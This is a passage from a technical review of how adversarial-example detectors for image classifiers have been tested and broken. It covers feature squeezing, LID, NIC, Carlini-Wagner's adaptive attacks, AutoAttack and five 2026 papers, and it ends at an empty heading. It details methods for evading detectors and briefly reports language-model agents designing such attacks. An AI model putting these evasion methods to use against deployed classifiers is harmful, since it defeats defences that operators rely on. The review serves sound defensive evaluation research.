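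LID scores higher than the rebuilt detector in every row, though not always by the large margins Ma and colleagues claim. On BIM-a, the difference is 0.4 points. Compared with the original figures, LID scores almost six points lower on JSMA.

The first two result columns describe the same method, but the hardest attack to detect differs between them. In the original test, BIM-b was the hardest and JSMA the easiest. In the rebuilt version, BIM-b was detected almost perfectly and FGSM was the hardest. One cause is probably that Feinman and colleagues trained one detector for all attacks, while Ma and colleagues trained a separate one for each. In the later test, uncertainty on its own had an AUC of 25.5% for BIM-b, so these images usually had lower uncertainty than clean or noisy ones. A detector trained on BIM-b alone can learn to discount uncertainty or even reverse it, but a detector that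 must also catch JSMA can't.

The networks also differ. The original test used CW0 as its last attack and the later test probably used CW2, so the Carlini-Wagner row probably compares two different attacks.

Attack confidence also affects LID. Ma and colleagues used default attack settings and left the effect of higher confidence to later work. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, studied this effect on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and concluded that LID's ability to characterise adversarial examples is limited. LID was ineffective when the attacker had made the images on a different network.

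### NIC and surprise adequacy

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, a different group from the one behind LID, came much closer to repeating the feature squeezing test. They reused its attack parameters, its two target rules and the same sources of attack code. (They describe the least-likely class as the digit most dissimilar to the original and give turning a 1 into an 8 as an example, although 8 is one of the easier targets for a 1.)

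NIC learns what normally happens inside the network on clean images and flags departures from it. It makes two kinds of check:

- **Values.** For each layer, a one-class support vector machine, which learns the boundary of a single group of examples, models the activations that clean images produce.
- **Provenance.** For each layer, NIC trains a small extra classifier that guesses the digit from that layer alone. It then models which pairs of guesses normally occur in neighbouring layers. If one layer points strongly to a 0 and the next to a 7, and clean images hardly ever do this, the image is suspicious.

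Another one-class machine combines all the checks. Like the two squeezers, the value and provenance checks suit different attacks. Checking values works better on most L∞ attacks, which shift many activations slightly in the first layers, while checking provenance works better on most L0 attacks, which disturb few neurons at first but change which ones are active in later layers.

On three MNIST networks, NIC detected every adversarial example from FGSM, BIM, JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attacks, with false positive rates of 2.5%, 3.8% and 3.7%. The NIC paper also advertises eleven attacks, but this is a different set of eleven. It consists of seven attacks, including DeepFool, each counted once regardless of target, and four that alter the content of the scene, such as by adding spots of dirt or changing the lighting.

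The NIC paper also tested MagNet and found that it detected L∞ attacks well and L0 attacks poorly. This is compatible with MagNet's overall detection rate of 95.61% in the other test. If all 19 images it missed there were CW0 images, it would have caught only about 80% of that group.

Surprise adequacy was originally a way to choose useful inputs for testing a network. Kim (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, defines the surprise of an input as the difference between the network's behaviour on it and on the training data. As the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) explains, one version estimates how likely the network is to have seen something similar in training, using a density much like that of Feinman and colleagues. The other uses distances between patterns of neuron activations. Both could serve as detectors, since adversarial examples should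 be surprising. But the main result is that retraining on surprising inputs improved accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5%, which is a measure of the retrained classifier and can't be listed as a detection rate.

### Which figures can be compared

| Detector | Attacks on MNIST | Trained on attacks? | Must not flag | Result on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and uncertainty (2017) | FGSM, BIM-a, BIM-b, JSMA, CW0; no target rule stated | Yes | Clean and noisy images | AUC of 92.6% over all attacks |
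| LID (2018) | FGSM, BIM-a, BIM-b, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner; no target rule stated | Yes | Clean and noisy images | AUC of 92.2% to 99.8%, depending on the attack |
| Feature squeezing (2018) | FGSM, BIM; JSMA, CW0, CW2 and CW∞ with Next and LL | No | Clean images | 98.2% detected at 3.98% false positives, 78.8% at 0.40% |
| MagNet (2017), as run by Xu and colleagues | Same images as feature squeezing | No | Clean images | 95.6% detected at 0.40% false positives |
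| NIC (2019) | Same settings as feature squeezing, plus attacks on content | No | Clean images | 100% detected at 2.5% to 3.8% false positives |

The safest comparisons are between detectors tested in the same paper. Feature squeezing was compared with MagNet at 0.40% false positives, and LID with the rebuilt density and uncertainty detector, each pair on the same attacked images and the same network.

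AUC can't be converted into a detection rate. If 90% of attacked images score above every clean image and the other 10% score like clean ones, the AUC is 95%, and the detector catches about 90% of the attacks at a 4% false positive rate. If the clean and attacked scores instead follow two bell curves of equal width, the same AUC gives a detection rate of only about 72% at that false positive rate. Feature squeezing has an AUC of 99.4%, which looks better than most of the LID figures, but the tests differed. Its test had no noisy images, which made the task easier, but its detector had no examples of the attacks to learn from, which made it harder.

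Feature squeezing and NIC are the best detectors to compare across papers, because their attack settings match and their false positive rates are similar. The difference between feature squeezing's 98% detection rate and NIC's 100% is eight images, seven of them from CW0. NIC is probably better on that attack, as it caught every CW0 image on all three networks. On the other eight settings, feature squeezing missed only one of 340 images, so those results barely distinguish the two detectors.

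## Does detecting these attacks show that a detector is secure?

Feature squeezing's 98% and NIC's 100% detection rates were measured against static attacks. Calling a detector secure is the much stronger claim that, for almost every digit, no image within the allowed distance both fools the classifier and gets past the detector.

With an L∞ limit of 0.3 and 256 grey levels, a black pixel can take 77 values and a grey one can take more. Each digit therefore has more than 10¹⁴⁷⁸ permitted variants, and the feature squeezing test tried at most ten per digit. Attacking more digits would make the detection rate more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the detector catches other kinds of image, because each attack keeps returning the same kind. CW2, for example, looks for the nearest image that satisfies κ, regardless of whether the detector would miss it.

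No number of detected adversarial images can prove that a detector is secure, because a single image that evades it would show that it isn't. The value of a test therefore depends on how hard the tester looked for such an image.

### Ten detectors, three attackers

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, using CW2 at each of their three levels of attacker knowledge. They attacked the classifier alone (zero knowledge), the classifier and detector together (perfect knowledge), and a substitute detector trained on separate data (limited knowledge).

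The table shows nine of the detectors on MNIST. Without a detector, CW2 needed an average L2 distance of 2.05.

| Detector | Static CW2 attack | Average L2 of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 98.5% detected | 2.26 |
| Separate network that labels images clean or adversarial | 98% detected | 2.31 |
| Density in the last hidden layer | Detected, no rate given | 3.81 |
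| Uncertainty when units switch off at random | 75% detected | 3.68 |
| 3 × 3 averaging blur | 80% of low-confidence images no longer fool the classifier | No increase |
| Principal components of the image | Detected, no rate given | Evaded, no figure given |
| Classifier that sees only the main components | Not reported | Less than for an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of the hidden layers | 62% detected, with 37% false positives at the first stage | Not needed |
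| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | No difference found with 100 images | Not needed |

The tenth detector reads the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images but only 81% of CW2 images, and at that setting it also flagged 28% of clean images.

Six of the ten did much worse against the static CW2 attack than their inventors had believed. They had mostly tested against weaker attacks.

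One detector passed the static test on MNIST largely because of the dataset's black borders, which have little to do with adversarial examples in general. It used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training set. Adversarial digits used the last patterns far more than clean digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels, which are nearly always black in MNIST but slightly grey after an attack. The last 74 patterns describe almost nothing else. An attacker can leave the border unchanged, and the difference disappears on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

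### Attacking the classifier and the detector at once

To attack a separate detector network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier. Let D(x) be the detector's output, positive when it flags the image. They added an eleventh class to the ten digits, with the score

G(x)₁₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ.

Suppose the largest digit logit is 5. If D is 0.5, the eleventh score is 7.5, so the merged network labels the input "adversarial". If D is −0.4, the eleventh score is 3, so the network outputs the digit. CW2 can attack the merged network like any other classifier. If it makes the network output a chosen digit, it has fooled both the classifier and the detector. The attack succeeded every time, and the distortion rose by only 13%.

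The same construction failed against the uncertainty detector, which still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner found that it failed because uncertainty depends on the probabilities instead of the logits, so no single value of c suited the whole search. They then drew several fixed versions of the randomised network and attacked them all together, reasoning that an image that fools every version will also produce stable predictions. This succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector largely withstands an attacker who knows everything about it.

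The attack on the density detector added a penalty that is zero once an image's density is above the median for training images. It started from an ordinary CW2 image and adjusted that image until the detector accepted it.

The detectors described as "broken" did not all fail to the same degree. On MNIST, the density and uncertainty detectors raised the distortion an attack needed by 86% and 80%, to a level that Carlini and Wagner say people may begin to notice. Carlini and Wagner also attacked the two measurements separately, whereas Feinman and colleagues combined them, which could make them harder to evade. On CIFAR-10, though, density failed even the static test, because the adversarial image had a higher density than the original photograph in 80% of cases.

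Keeping the detector's details secret helped little. Against the detector with an extra class, 98% of the images transferred from the attacker's copy, at an average distance of 5.3. The same kind of transfer attack also succeeded 98% of the time without a defence, at an average distance of 5.1. For the density detector, 5% of the training data was enough to build a substitute that worked as well as the real detector. Images made against the uncertainty detector transferred 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% more distortion.

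Carlini and Wagner's advice follows from these failures:

- Test with a strong iterative attack, and treat FGSM and JSMA only as a first check.
- Show that an attacker who knows the defence also fails.
- Report detection together with false positives, ideally at a false positive rate of 1%.
- Use more than MNIST.
- Publish the code, which the inventors of seven of the ten detectors had not done.

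They remark that most of the papers they examined followed none of this.

### The exchange over feature squeezing

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one by attacking an early version of feature squeezing, which was not among the ten. That version already combined one-bit pixels with a 2 × 2 median filter, but it flagged an image only if the score exceeded 0.3076.

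Their attack follows gradients through both the original image and the median-filtered copy. Rounding to one bit has no useful gradient, so the attack leaves the rounded copy out of the gradient and uses it only when computing the detector's score. The attack also restarts from random points near the seed image to explore different paths.

The untargeted attack succeeded on every MNIST image against the combined defenses, at an average L2 distance of 4.76. The average was 1.38 against an unprotected classifier, 1.57 against the median filter alone and 3.86 against one-bit rounding alone. Combining the two defenses therefore increased the distance by only 23% over rounding alone. He and colleagues call the distortion very small, which understates it, because it is more than three times the distance for an unprotected classifier.

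Xu and colleagues then ran the same attack code against their final detector, whose threshold of 0.0029 is about 100 times lower. The success rate fell to 68% without a target, 44% for next-class targets and 24% for least-likely-class targets. They attribute the drop to the lower threshold and a different MNIST network. The attack also took about 20 seconds per image, about 60 times as long as CW2.

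Their second reply was that even these successes mean little, because the attack could change pixels without limit. When they clipped the changes to an ε of 0.3, the untargeted attack succeeded on 1% of the images, and the targeted attacks succeeded on none with either target.

Sharma and Chen took a simpler route. They didn't adapt the attack to the detector at all, and just made standard attacks stronger. For CW2 that meant a higher κ, and for BIM a higher ε. They also used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds the L1 distance to CW2's objective:

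minimise c · f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂², with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1.

With β = 0, EAD is the same as CW2. On MNIST they set β to 0.01. Moving one pixel by 0.8 and moving four pixels by 0.4 have the same squared L2 distance, 0.64, but the L1 distances are 0.8 and 1.6, so EAD's L1 penalty favours a few large changes. This is probably why EAD works so well here, since one-bit rounding removes a change of 0.4 to a black pixel but not a change of 0.8.

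The next table gives success rates against the final MNIST detector, with the average L2 distance of the successful images in brackets.

| Attack | Untargeted | Next | LL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack, as run by Xu and colleagues | 68% (2.80) | 44% (4.14) | 24% (4.67) |
| CW2, κ = 10 | 0% (1.96) | 0% (2.75) | 0% (3.21) |
| CW2, κ = 40 | 87% (3.59) | 97% (4.94) | 100% (5.72) |
| EAD, κ = 20 | 80% (2.77) | 65% (3.75) | 78% (4.12) |
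| EAD, κ = 30 | 95% (3.26) | 97% (4.45) | 93% (4.77) |
| BIM, ε raised until success peaked | 100% (10.17) | 78% (8.23) | 67% (9.09) |

The second row agrees with the original static test, in which the detector caught every CW2 image. The third row changes only κ, and the detector misses nearly every image, so its perfect score on CW2 depended on using κ = 10.

At κ = 20, EAD succeeded more often than the adaptive attack in the first row on all three goals, with slightly less distortion, although it had no information about the detector. The two groups used different samples of 100 digits, but that can't explain a gap of 54 percentage points for least-likely-class targets. The adaptive attack may have done worse partly because Xu and colleagues kept the parameters that He and colleagues had chosen for a much looser threshold. A better adaptive attack would exceed its success rates of 68%,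 44% and 24%.

Another experiment by Xu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They made the cutoff for one-bit rounding random instead of fixing it at 0.5, and the attack's success rate fell to 17%, 16% and 8%. An attacker who prepared for cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at once raised the success rate to 47%, 35% and 29%, with larger changes to the images. The 29% is higher than the 24% against the fixed cutoff, even though the fixed cutoff should be easier to beat.

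### How much distortion is fair?

Xu and colleagues are right that an attack with no limit proves little, and some of the images they print are unrecognisable. But their figures at ε = 0.3 have two problems.

The clipping experiment changed images only after the attack had produced them. The adaptive attack minimises L2 distance, and its untargeted successes changed at least one pixel by 0.79 on average. Clipping such changes to 0.3 makes an adversarial image fail if it depended on them. An attack limited to 0.3 from the start would search for different changes, but none of the three papers reports an adaptive attack of that kind. It might well fail too, because one-bit rounding undoes nearly every change of 0.3 and the attacker must also get the rounded copy misclassified, but the clipping experiment doesn't test this.

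The limit is also stricter than in the static test, where Xu and colleagues counted JSMA, CW0 and CW2 images as successful attacks even though their largest pixel changes averaged between about 0.66 and 1. A limit of 0.3 would have excluded most of those images, which came from six of the ten attack settings. The images that evade the detector have ordinary L2 distances, averaging 2.80 for the untargeted adaptive attack, compared with 4.76 for BIM and 5.91 for FGSM in the static test.

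Sharma and Chen describe the EAD images as having minimal visual distortion, but concede that BIM visibly distorts digits at the high ε it needs. None of the three groups reports asking people to judge the images. The closest evidence is the JSMA survey by Papernot and colleagues, in which participants still read about 90% of digits with up to 112 pixels turned white, a change that can reach an L2 distance of 10.6. By that standard, most of the EAD images should be readable, but far fewer would qualify if the change must also go unnoticed. The dispute is about whether an attacker needs only readable digits or also unnoticed changes, and an ε of 0.3 is not a good test of either for an attack that changes a few pixels a lot.

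### What a static test is good for

A detector that fails against an attacker who doesn't know it exists will also fail against one who does. The static test is therefore a necessary check, and Carlini and Wagner expect any reasonable detector to pass it. The hidden-layer and statistical detectors failed it on MNIST, so there was no need to design an attack against either.

Testing on static images also takes little work, because the programs that make them already exist. An adaptive attack needs a new loss function for each detector, and the obvious choice may not work, as happened with the uncertainty detector. Researchers can also test different detectors on exactly the same static images, whereas adaptive images differ from one detector to the next.

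Some attackers are unaware of the defence. The static test is a good model of someone who downloads a standard attack and runs it on a classifier, but it has to cover the settings such a person might use. For example, an attacker may choose κ = 40 just to make images transfer between networks, and would then evade feature squeezing without having heard of it.

### A check that needs no attack

By 2021, researchers had guidelines and benchmarks for testing robust classifiers, including guidance that Carlini and others published in 2019. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) points out that they had nothing comparably strong for testing detectors. He proposes judging a claim about a detector by translating it into a claim about a classifier.

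Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε. For a given clean image x, this means that it accepts x and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Tramèr builds a classifier from it as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input x̂. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any image within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
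3. If no such image exists, guess.

This classifier is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose ε = 0.3 and an attacker has moved x by at most 0.15. The search in step 2 covers everything within 0.15 of x̂, including x, so it always finds an image. That image is at most 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3 from x, and the detector never accepts an image with a wrong label within that distance. If the detector is robust on 95% of images, the classifier is robust on at least 95% too.

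The proof works for any distance measure and any number of classes. It assumes a deterministic detector, though only for simplicity, and a false alarm on a clean image counts as an error. However, the search in step 2 is a hard optimisation problem for a neural network, so nobody could use the classifier in practice.

Tramèr argues that even an impractical classifier would be surprising, because nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness. He points to growing evidence that the limit is training data, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. This argument rests on experience with classifiers and isn't part of the proof.

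On CIFAR-10, for example, a claim that a detector is 90% robust at ε = 8/255 implies that a classifier can be 90% robust at 4/255. The best classifier at the time, without extra training data, reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors on three datasets. Twelve of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known, which none of the papers mentioned. Later attacks, including those in a 2020 study of adaptive attacks by Tramèr and others, completely broke many of these detectors.

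The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε, if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. The detector then rejects some clean images too. (This direction needs a point halfway between any two images. L2 and L∞ always provide one, but L0 doesn't, since two images that differ in three pixels have no exact midpoint.)

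The check is much less demanding on MNIST, where an overstated claim about a detector can pass it easily. If we read the feature squeezing figures at ε = 0.3 as a worst-case claim, they put robustness at roughly 95%, counting false alarms as errors. That would imply a classifier with about 95% robust accuracy at ε = 0.15. Such a classifier would not be surprising, because the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD images still classified 89.3% of digits correctly under their attack at ε = 0.3.

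The check also applies only to claims about every image within ε, so it does not apply to someone who reports only a detection rate on ten attack settings.

### Can software design the adaptive attack?

The direct test is still an attack designed for the particular defence, but people who can design one are scarce. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether large language models can design such attacks unaided. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises in the style of security competitions, but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real defences but only 54% of the exercises, so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real defences.

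Those results date from March 2025, and newer models may do considerably better. If agents become reliable at adaptive attacks, a tester could run one against every new detector with little more effort than a static test takes now. If an agent's attack failed, the tester would still need to scrutinize it as Carlini and Wagner scrutinized their own first attack on the uncertainty detector.

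## Why are these attacks on MNIST still in use?

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed that a detector can catch these attacks and still fail against an attacker who knows about the detector. They also advised researchers to test on more than MNIST. New papers still use these attacks and MNIST, though rarely all ten settings.

### Five papers from 2026

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) comes closest to the old set of attacks. Its method corrects altered images that a detector has already flagged, by attacking each one again until its label changes. Since most attacks leave an image just across a class boundary, the new label is usually the original one.

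In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) try to detect adversarial examples from a chip's power consumption. They ran small networks on two microcontrollers and recorded the power consumption of the last layer. Their detector flags an input if its power trace differs too much from those of clean inputs with the same predicted class. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) is a teaching study that attacks an MNIST classifier with FGSM and PGD.

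The other two papers test on colour images. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a network trained to match images with captions, and checks how well an image fits phrases such as "An image with corrupted pixels". *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a network's internal response to an image is from its usual responses to clean images. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies.

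| Paper | Images | Attacks from the old set | Other attacks | Targets | Attack software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morimoto and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | FGSM, BIM, CW, JSMA | DeepFool, LocalSearch, HopSkipJump | None, or the second to fifth most likely class | Foolbox |
| Paul and Zuzak | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, CW with all three distances | PGD | 0→6 in one experiment | Not named |
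| Hummel and colleagues | MNIST | FGSM | PGD | None | Their own notebooks |
| Krakover and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet, StreetSurfaceVis | FGSM, BIM, CW | PGD, DeepFool, AutoAttack, Square | None | torchattacks |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | FGSM, BIM, CW2 | DeepFool, Diff-PGD | Not named | Not named |

FGSM appears in all five papers, a Carlini-Wagner attack in four, BIM in three and JSMA in one. Five papers are far too few to measure how common the attacks are, but they show that the attacks are still in use.

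### What happened to the two target rules

Next-class and least-likely-class targets no longer appear in this small group. Morimoto and colleagues come closest, targeting the second, third, fourth or fifth most likely class. MNIST has ten classes, so the least likely would rank tenth.

Their results suggest that dropping the targets loses information. The next table gives the share of altered digits that their method corrected when it used FGSM for the second attack. The average L2 size of the original attack is in brackets.

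| Attack | No target | Second class | Third class | Fifth class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% (4.34) | 99.0% (4.13) | 29.9% (10.13) | 17.2% (12.63) |
| BIM | 99.9% (2.49) | 99.2% (2.50) | 96.6% (2.88) | 87.1% (3.39) |
| CW | 100% (1.40) | 99.3% (1.42) | 98.2% (1.65) | 94.8% (1.99) |
| JSMA | 99.3% (2.96) | 98.8% (2.71) | 95.5% (3.01) | 87.0% (3.50) |

The method looks almost perfect against untargeted attacks, but its performance drops for every attack as the target class becomes less likely. The trend suggests that targeting the least likely class would lower it further.

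The collapse under FGSM is less alarming than it looks. An L2 distance of 12.63 on an MNIST image means a root mean square change of 0.45 per pixel, so ε must have averaged at least 0.45. That is close to 0.5, where an attacker can turn any digit into a grey square, so many of those images may no longer have a correct label to recover.

### Reasons that researchers give

Morimoto and colleagues say they followed guidelines for evaluating defences and wanted a diverse set of attacks without near-duplicates. The old set fits this aim well because FGSM and BIM limit the L∞ norm of the perturbation, CW2 minimises its L2 norm, and JSMA changes few pixels.

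*NCCR* (2025) reports a weakness in its detector on MNIST that testing with only FGSM and PGD would have missed. After training on FGSM or PGD images, the detector scored above 0.99 out of 1 on FGSM images but only about 0.92 on JSMA images. Training on JSMA images raised the latter score to 0.95, while the detectors it was compared with scored above 0.99. The paper attributes the weakness to the way JSMA changes a few pixels heavily.

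Another stated reason is to limit computation. Hummel and colleagues chose FGSM because it takes little computation and is easy to interpret, which they say suits teaching and benchmarks such as MNIST. They trained their classifier for only two passes through the data. Krakover and colleagues used AutoAttack, a stronger modern test, but for two of their four classifiers they left it out of the comparisons with older detectors because those detectors needed too much computation.

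Researchers also want their results to be comparable with earlier ones. Morimoto and colleagues built their MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers to match those of the correction method they wanted to beat. Krakover and colleagues included an older network, ResNet34, because the original Mahalanobis detector had used it. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with that detector and with LID, both from 2018. They called their four attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 "representative" without explaining the choice. The Mahalanobis paper used the same four, so habit or comparability is a likely reason.

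### Reasons that are easier to infer than to prove

Ready-made code surely helps keep these attacks in use. CleverHans, Foolbox, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and torchattacks all let a researcher run several of them in a few lines of code. EvadeML-Zoo, the toolkit that Xu and colleagues released with feature squeezing, also accepts the next-class and least-likely-class targets as named options.

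Researchers rarely say they chose an attack because a library contained it, but there is some evidence that libraries influence the choice. Morimoto and colleagues left LocalSearch, an attack that changes a few pixels without using gradients, out of their targeted experiment partly because of a limitation in Foolbox. They also used Foolbox's default settings for every attack. The defaults are a reasonable starting point, but Sharma and Chen beat feature squeezing by changing little more than κ.

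MNIST's small size probably matters for Paul and Zuzak. Their classifier has to fit on a microcontroller, and every test image requires a physical measurement. A network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer is convenient for this setup, although they also ran a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10.

Attacks that are no longer the strongest test of a classifier can also be useful as components of defences. Morimoto and colleagues describe a detector called Attack as Defense, which attacks each incoming image with BIM, JSMA or a black-box method and counts the steps needed to change its label. Altered images usually need fewer steps than clean ones. Another detector does the same with a Carlini-Wagner attack.

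### Why MNIST makes defence look easy

One-bit rounding barely changes a digit, but it would destroy much of a photograph, which has shades across the whole range.

Feature squeezing detects attacks much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Its best MNIST version caught every successful FGSM image, but its best CIFAR-10 version caught only 21%. Over all attacks, the detection rate was 98% on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10. Squeezing also changes the classifier's output on clean photographs much more than on clean digits. To stay within 5% false positives, Xu and colleagues had to raise the detection threshold from 0.0029 for MNIST to about 1.14 for CIFAR-10, on a scale that ends at 2. The detector therefore flags an altered photograph only if squeezing changes the output by more than half the maximum.

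Even on MNIST, the number of grey levels that pixels are rounded to has to suit the attack. Hummel and colleagues rounded PGD images with ε = 0.15 to 16 levels, which raised accuracy only from 32.47% to 46.56%. If the levels are evenly spaced, a black pixel raised to 0.15 rounds to 0.133, so most of the change survives, as it did with two-bit feature squeezing.

### When every score is close to perfect

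An easy dataset also makes it hard to tell methods apart. Hummel and colleagues measured their classifier's accuracy at several values of ε:

| ε | FGSM | PGD | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.5 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.7 |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.9 |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.3 |

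At the usual ε of 0.3, one step of FGSM does nearly as well as 20 steps of PGD, because both fool this undefended network almost every time. PGD's advantage shows only at intermediate values of ε. A paper that reports only ε = 0.3 could make the two attacks look interchangeable.

Detectors also score near the maximum on MNIST. *NCCR* acknowledges that the MNIST results are so close to 1 that its advantage is "not as apparent", although its own JSMA scores are an exception. Paul and Zuzak report four errors in 46,000 MNIST tests on one chip and two on the other. With so few errors, a later detector has almost no room to do better.

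The attacks in that test may also have been weak. Paul and Zuzak used FGSM and PGD with ε from 0.01 to 0.1. Even at ε = 0.1, Hummel and colleagues' classifier would still classify 85% of FGSM images and 75% of PGD images correctly. Paul and Zuzak don't report how often their attacks succeeded, so it's unclear whether their network was more fragile or they counted only the successful attacks.

They did test an attacker who knows about the detector, but this attacker only weakens a standard attack until the detector accepts the image. In 500 runs per attack, no accepted image still fooled the classifier. However, they started from one representative image per dataset and never optimised an image to produce a normal power trace. In their measurements, unusual power consumption went together with unusual activations in the last layer, so an attacker could try searching for an image whose activations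 look normal for the wrong class.

MNIST can make attacks, as well as defences, look stronger than they are. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label, not gradients. In tests by Morimoto and colleagues, it changed MNIST digits by an average L2 distance of 1.59, only 14% more than the Carlini-Wagner attack. On ImageNet, its average was 23.07, about 150 times the Carlini-Wagner attack's 0.154. Searching without gradients is manageable with 784 pixels but much harder with the many thousands of values in a photograph.

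### What a robust MNIST network learns

Adversarial training on MNIST may partly amount to learning to round pixel values. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues found that only three of the 32 filters in the first layer of their robust network were active. Each had a single non-zero weight, so it scaled each pixel separately, subtracted a constant and set negative results to zero.

Suppose the constant is 0.3 and the scale is 1. A black pixel that an attacker raises to 0.3 still gives 0, like an untouched black pixel. A white pixel that drops to 0.7 gives 0.4, which is still clearly different from black. Such a filter removes most of an L∞ attack from the background before it reaches the rest of the network. It can't do the same for photographs, where a difference of 0.3 between two pixels may be an important part of the picture.

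Lukas Schott and others examined the same network in 2018. They found that it did not do much better than rounding the input to black and white. It was still highly vulnerable to L2 attacks, and more vulnerable to L0 attacks than an undefended network. The L0 result fits the network's thresholding filters, since a pixel changed from black to white passes through a threshold. The network also classified unrecognisable images with high confidence.

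Schott and his co-authors concluded that MNIST was far from solved, though these findings can also be read as a reason to abandon it. A defence that withstands attacks under all three distances on MNIST would be a real achievement, and the images are small enough that running many attacks on each one is practical. The problem is mainly with testing under one distance and treating the result as evidence of general robustness.

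### AutoAttack: removing the settings

The old attacks leave a lot to the tester, who has to choose step sizes, numbers of steps, κ and a range for c. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to remove most of these choices. The tester supplies a distance and a value of ε, and AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have survived so far:

1. APGD, a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls, using the cross-entropy loss.
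2. APGD again, aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss based on differences between logits.
3. FAB, which searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary.
4. Square, which changes random square patches and uses the network's outputs but no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Square is there partly to catch defences that merely spoil the gradients.

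The logit loss deals directly with the problem that made defensive distillation look strong. In its basic form, it is

−(Z(x)_y − max{Z(x)ᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (Z₁ − Z₃),

where y is the correct class, and Z₁ and Z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 5, 2 and 0 and the first class correct, the loss is −3/5 = −0.6. If distillation multiplies all the logits by 100, the loss is −300/500, which is again −0.6. The attack therefore gets the same information from both networks, while the cross-entropy of the distilled one rounds to zero.

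On MNIST at ε = 0.3, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust network to about 88.5%. PGD, an older method, had already come within a percentage point of that when used carefully, lowering accuracy to 89.3% with 20 random starts. AutoAttack's main benefit is that it gives testers a strong result without requiring such care.

But a stronger attack on the classifier isn't necessarily harder to detect. Krakover and colleagues first tried a simple version of their detector on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small colour photographs. It had an AUC of 87.8% for AutoAttack but only 66.3% for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 66.8% for DeepFool. This is probably because AutoAttack was allowed an ε of 8/255, while the other two search for the smallest change that works. Replacing all the older attacks with AutoAttack would have left out this detector's hardest cases.

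### Faster searches for the smallest change

CW2 finds small changes but repeats its search for many values of c. In 2019, *Decoupling Direction and Norm* introduced an attack that avoids this repetition. On MNIST, the attack's average distance after 1,000 steps was within a few per cent of what CW2 reached with up to 90,000.

The fast minimum-norm attack, which Maura Pintor and others published in 2021, extends the idea to L0, L1, L2 and L∞. It has no c at all. Instead it adjusts the permitted distance as it goes:

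1. Estimate the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the logits by the rate at which it closes.
2. Take a step that reduces the gap, and move the image back inside the permitted distance if it has gone too far.
3. If the image now fools the network, shrink the permitted distance by a few per cent. If it no longer does, enlarge it by a few per cent.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller adjustments, and keep the closest adversarial example.

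For instance, with an adjustment of 5%, a success at a distance of 2.0 lowers the limit to 1.9. The image eventually moves back and forth across the boundary near its closest point, and each step needs only one gradient.

Few-pixel attacks have improved too. σ-zero, by Antonio Cinà and others (2024), replaces the count of changed pixels with a smooth approximation,

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ).

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a pixel, a change of 0.01 as 0.09 and no change as 0. Gradient descent can follow the slope of the sum of these values. After each step, σ-zero also sets the smallest changes to exactly zero. It raises the cutoff while the image still fools the network and lowers it when the image no longer does.

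Unlike CW0, σ-zero works in a single run and can change a pixel again later. Its inventors report that it beat the other few-pixel attacks they tried on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in both success rate and number of changed pixels. Most of those attacks were recent, so the results don't directly measure how much worse JSMA and CW0 perform.

These newer methods improve the search for an image that fools the classifier. None of them accounts for a detector unless the tester adds it to the loss, so replacing JSMA with σ-zero still gives a static test.

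### What current guidance asks for

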